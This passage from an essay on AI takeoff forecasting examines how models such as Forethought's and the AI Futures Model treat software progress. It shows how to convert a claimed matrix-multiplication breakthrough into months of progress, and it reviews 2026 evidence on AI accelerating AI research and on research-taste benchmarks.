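| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
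| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimated speedup is based partly on surveys. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the speed of progress is proportional to a power of compute, the exponent is only 0.22, compared with 0.5 in Forethought's model and about 0.67 in Ho and Whitfill's. The researchers may have underestimated how much they depend on compute, or spending shares may exaggerate that dependence.

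The distance to the limit is the least certain quantity. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. They then guess how much further AI could improve on human learning, such as by a factor of 3 to 300 from better teaching material.

The simulations give these chances for progress measured at recent rates:

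| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its recent gains to produce the same increase.

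These results assume σ = 1, so the speed of research has no upper limit. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, even the median initial speedup of 8 would be impossible. With ρ = −0.2, 900 times the labour gives a speedup of about 10, which is enough for the median but not for the top of the range. However, the simulations leave out growth in compute, which would speed up progress.

### What *AI 2027* assumed

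The forecast behind *AI 2027* estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. For the second estimate, the forecasters listed milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next. They then divided these times by the speedup they expected from AI. For example, a step that would take humans ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times faster.

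The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, describes several problems with the original version of its model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The original coding forecast implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever. When improvements do get harder to find, as in Forethought's equation, the effect of that doubling fades over time. The original also treated labour as the only input to software progress and ignored compute for experiments.

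With median settings, the new model moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from diminishing returns and a smaller estimate of how much AI helps before it can fully automate coding. Including compute for experiments added roughly another year. The rest came from slower growth in compute and staff and from other changes to the estimates.

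The takeoff forecast also became slower. In the original forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The new model relies on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. The doublings still get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

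A fast takeoff is still possible with a slower median, partly because the new model lets compute grow. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three years.

The dates have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The update also accounts for the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden tried a simpler version of this adjustment, and it barely changed their results.

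These revisions mostly concern how forecasters turn trends into dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. The 2026 update depends less on this parameter because it also uses revenue and the speedup that programmers get from AI.

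### Where a breakthrough enters the models

None of these models represents individual algorithms, and none depends on a theorem about running time. A breakthrough can affect the forecast only by changing one of a few general quantities:

| Model | Source of software progress | Quantity a breakthrough could change |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's simulations | AI labour, with fixed compute | Software efficiency, r or the distance to the limit |
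| Whitfill and Wu | Labour and either compute or experiments | Algorithm quality, or how easily labour replaces compute |
| Original *AI 2027* takeoff model | Research between milestones | The time humans would need for a step |
| AI Futures Model | Coding, research taste and experiments | Software efficiency, or how fast research taste improves |

Past breakthroughs are already part of the measured trends, so a forecaster who extends those trends implicitly assumes that researchers will keep making breakthroughs. Adding a predicted discovery on top could count the same progress twice. Davidson and Houlden say that they underestimate the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes because their smooth trends leave out both radical new paradigms and the possibility that the current paradigm stops working.

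The fastest scenarios rely on a discrete change. Davidson and Houlden write that AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year without either a major paradigm shift or 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, which is far beyond their estimated limit. They think the paradigm shift is more likely.

The *AI 2027* story, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, includes specific breakthroughs, such as a way for models to pass more information between reasoning steps than written text can hold. These are changes to how models think and learn, not proofs that a task needs fewer steps, and the numerical forecast doesn't depend on them. In the later update, Kokotajlo names learning continuously from experience and learning from less data as the two most plausible gaps in current AI. He suspects that AI could speed up research dramatically without closing either gap, and expects paradigm shifts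 of this kind to follow soon afterwards, so he sees them more as a result of the acceleration than as its cause.

Epoch AI's essay gives new discoveries a more central role. If many past gains came from using a few methods at larger scales, those gains will stop growing once compute is fixed. An explosion would then need new methods that save far more compute at the scale developers already have, or a great many smaller improvements. The author suspects both are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but accepts that a large population of very capable AI researchers might succeed. Better training data could also keep progress going without any new algorithm.

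## Entering a claimed breakthrough in a takeoff forecast

Takeoff models don't represent individual algorithms, so a forecaster has to turn a claimed breakthrough into a change in one of the general quantities the models use. Suppose a team announces a method that halves the time spent on matrix products in training, and that these products take up 70% of a large training run's time. This invented case is generous, since the best measured gain from Strassen's method on graphics chips is 22%.

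### From a faster operation to months of progress

By Amdahl's law, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/2) ≈ 1.54

The developer can use the time saved to train for longer on the same chips, so effective compute also rises 1.54 times. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Gains of this kind multiply, so we convert one into time by comparing logarithms:

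log 1.54 / log 6 ≈ 0.24 years

The method is therefore worth about three months of algorithmic progress. It is worth nearly five months if the yearly fall is only threefold, and less than two months if the fall is twentyfold.

Overall progress is faster than this because developers also use more compute each year. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the method adds about 0.07 points, while the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. The method is therefore worth about seven weeks of overall progress.

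When the method is announced, it may not be known whether it works at the sizes and precision that developers use. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 40% chance of halving the computation for real matrices and, if it does, a 50% chance that training stays stable with its rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. The chance of the full gain is then 20%. The forecaster might add a 30% chance that a modified version saves a tenth of the computation.

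| Outcome | Chance | Speedup of the whole run | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the cost of the products | 20% | 1.54 times | 2.9 months |
| Saves a tenth of the cost | 30% | 1.08 times | 0.5 months |
| Saves nothing | 50% | none | 0 |

The average gain is about three weeks. The probabilities should be multiplied by the months gained, not by the speedup, because 20% of 1.54 is 0.31, which would mean that training had become slower. To estimate whether takeoff will start before a certain date, it is better to run the forecast once for each row and weight the results by probability, since none of the three outcomes is a gain of three weeks.

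### One-off gains and faster progress

A forecaster also has to decide whether the method will raise efficiency once or make all later progress faster after developers adopt it. The table compares the one-off gain with a discovery that speeds up algorithmic progress by 10% from then on.

| Time since adoption | One-off gain of 1.54 times | Progress 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.9 months ahead | 1.2 months ahead |
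| 3 years | 2.9 months ahead | 3.6 months ahead |
| 10 years | 2.9 months ahead | 12 months ahead |

In Forethought's takeoff model, once AI does all the research and hardware is fixed, the speed of progress depends only on the current level of software efficiency. Multiplying that level by 1.54 moves the forecast ahead to a point it would have reached anyway, without changing the shape of the rest of the curve. At the median settings, the first doubling after full automation takes 11 days, so a gain equal to three months of progress today would equal about a week of progress then.

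Whether the doublings get shorter depends on r, the returns to research. A one-off gain doesn't change r, but a discovery about how to do research could. For example, if small experiments reliably predicted the behaviour of large models, researchers would depend less on compute. Raising the weight of labour in Forethought's equation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases r from 1.2 to 1.44. Each doubling would then start out 7% shorter than the last, instead of 3% shorter.

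An asymptotic speedup can provide both a one-time gain and a small continuing one, because larger models use larger matrices. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year and developers split the growth equally between the model and its training text, the number of parameters doubles each year. The width of the matrices then doubles every two to three years, depending on whether developers also add layers. Each doubling of width allows one more level of Strassen's recursion, which removes at most an eighth of the multiplications. The continuing gain is therefore very slow, and it would largely stop if hardware were fixed.

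Reasoning models are a better example of a discovery that brought both kinds of gain. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, and the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Even so, a forecaster who had entered reasoning models as a single jump would have missed most of their effect.

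### Common errors

The right entry for the 9/4 theorem today is close to zero, because nobody can run the algorithm on matrices with 10,000 rows. The most tempting error is to enter the theorem itself as the gain. At that size, going from n^3 to n^(9/4) operations is a thousandfold reduction if you ignore constants, which looks like almost four years of progress at a sixfold yearly rate. Even if the algorithm achieved that reduction in practice, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to eight months, because the 30% of the training run that isn't matrix multiplication would take as long as before.

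Double counting is harder to notice. A sixfold yearly fall in compute is equivalent to about four gains of 1.54 times, so the trend already includes about one discovery of this size every three months. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds the new method gets a ninefold fall for the year, which is right only if the method comes on top of the usual supply of improvements. If it is this quarter's expected improvement, it confirms the trend and the forecast should stay at sixfold. If discoveries of this size started to arrive every month, the forecaster should raise the rate instead of adding them one at a time.

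Adoption also takes time. Suppose engineers need six months to write and test the software, and the next large training run takes another three. The method then won't affect finished models for nine months, so a six-month forecast should leave it out, except for its effect on any experiments that can use it earlier. Delay would matter even more during a fast takeoff. If the method saves only a week, a one-month wait is about four times as long as the time saved.

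### Whether the earlier cases apply to takeoff

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's AI systems settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was a natural test of whether theorems make AI cheaper to train, and the proofs alone did not. The new matrix algorithms are faster only on impossibly large matrices, and training a neural network doesn't normally involve solving linear programs or satisfiability problems. Quantum machine learning had already produced large speedups on paper without making training cheaper.

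But these cases are a biased sample. Galactic algorithms are famous because nobody can use them, and researchers have examined quantum machine learning closely partly because its early promises were so large. Someone who had studied only the fast Fourier transform would expect theorems to be extremely useful. Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families are a fairer sample, in which some families improved greatly and many hardly improved.

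The cases also provide little evidence about the total amount of progress, because any kind of efficiency gain counts in a takeoff model. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1% without changing how running time grows with input size. A thousand 1% savings would multiply to a factor of about 20,000, if there were that many to find.

AI engineers might also shrink the constant factors that make theoretical algorithms useless. The exponent 9/4 is 0.75 below the schoolbook exponent, so by the crossover formula an algorithm with a penalty of 1,000 would match the schoolbook algorithm at 10,000 rows. With a penalty of 500, it would halve the computation at that size, as in the invented case, and the known lower bounds don't rule this out. However, the explicit construction described earlier needs blocks with more than 10^1500 rows, which better programming can't fit on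 a chip, so somebody would first have to find a much smaller scheme.

AI systems may be well suited to that search, because a computer can check a proposed scheme quickly. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that AI can often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, provided the results are easy to verify with few resources. But a small scheme with an exponent near 9/4 may not exist, in which case faster searching won't help.

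The best objection is that a new learning method doesn't have to resemble a complexity theorem. Transformers take more steps than LSTMs to read a long text, yet they learn more from the same training compute. The failures in quantum computing would not have helped anyone predict that. The earlier cases justify a heavy discount when the only evidence is a proved step count, but not when a developer has already trained a good model for half the usual cost.

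### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI that does research well may change a takeoff forecast more than any other discovery, because it could raise the rate of progress and not just the level of capability. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking the share of a company's AI research that is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

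*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure of 26%.

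A share of research also differs from a speedup. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only 1.35 times faster. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if researchers can't do without their non-coding work, faster coding can increase their output only up to a limit.

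Greenblatt estimated in April that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as if they worked 1.6 times faster, but that they made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, algorithmic progress also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

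We can roughly reproduce this. If labour and compute matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. If algorithms account for 70% of overall progress, then

overall speedup = 0.7 × √(labour speedup) + 0.3

| Labour speedup | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |

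The first row slightly overstates the effect of Greenblatt's figure by treating all research labour as engineering. The second row uses the average answer from a survey of Anthropic staff about their model Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that answer because an earlier study had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd thought that Mythos was probably ahead of the trend by chance or because of an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase brings future capabilities forward, but the company can't keep repeating it.

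By November there was better evidence for a lasting change. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

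The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and it mainly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate. The unreleased models make the faster rate look lasting.

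Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, used its figures and the same square-root rule to calculate that doubling overall progress would take a labour speedup of roughly 4 to 9 times (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The figure today is probably nearer 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. For the same reason, a fixed labour speedup can't sustain the faster rate for long, so AI would have to keep making researchers faster.

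Greenblatt's April estimate now looks too low for Anthropic, but the reasoning behind it still holds. Doubling the pace of progress took something like a tenfold speedup in labour. The acceleration began almost a year before the 9/4 proof, so the theorem can't have caused it. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic is now 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra suggests, halving the computation for matrix products would be worth only four or five weeks of progress there instead of three months.

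### Measuring research taste

A good researcher must choose experiments well, not just work quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and limits.

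The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In Forethought's equation, each doubling has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments, which makes research about 23% faster. A trend like this is a rate gain, because research speeds up again every three months.

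When Jaffe and Sherburn entered the trend in the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that progress would keep accelerating through better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. The matrix method would not have an effect this large even without a discount, since its full gain would move the date by only three months.

They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue. The tasks also give quick, checkable feedback, which much frontier research does not. The acceleration appears only in how fast models reach a given score, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

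AI does less well at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with work that human researchers later published. The AI proposals matched the broad directions of that work but did far worse on concrete approaches. A forecaster who expects AI to invent the next transformer should give these results some weight, although neither benchmark measures whether an unusual idea would have worked.

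### A warning from recent forecasts

Doubting a theorem's practical value is no reason to expect slow AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

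Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. But Todd overestimated AI companies' revenue, and correctly expected little effect on the wider economy so far.

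One of Todd's mistakes was to treat an increase in the rate of AI progress as if it might be temporary. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

A forecaster should therefore discount the specific step that lacks evidence, such as the assumption that a matrix algorithm works at the sizes used in practice. If the forecaster credits a new method with three weeks of progress and it turns out to be worth three months, the forecast will be a little over two months behind. Halving the whole rate of progress out of general caution risks a much larger error, because if the trend continues, the forecast will be a year behind after two years.
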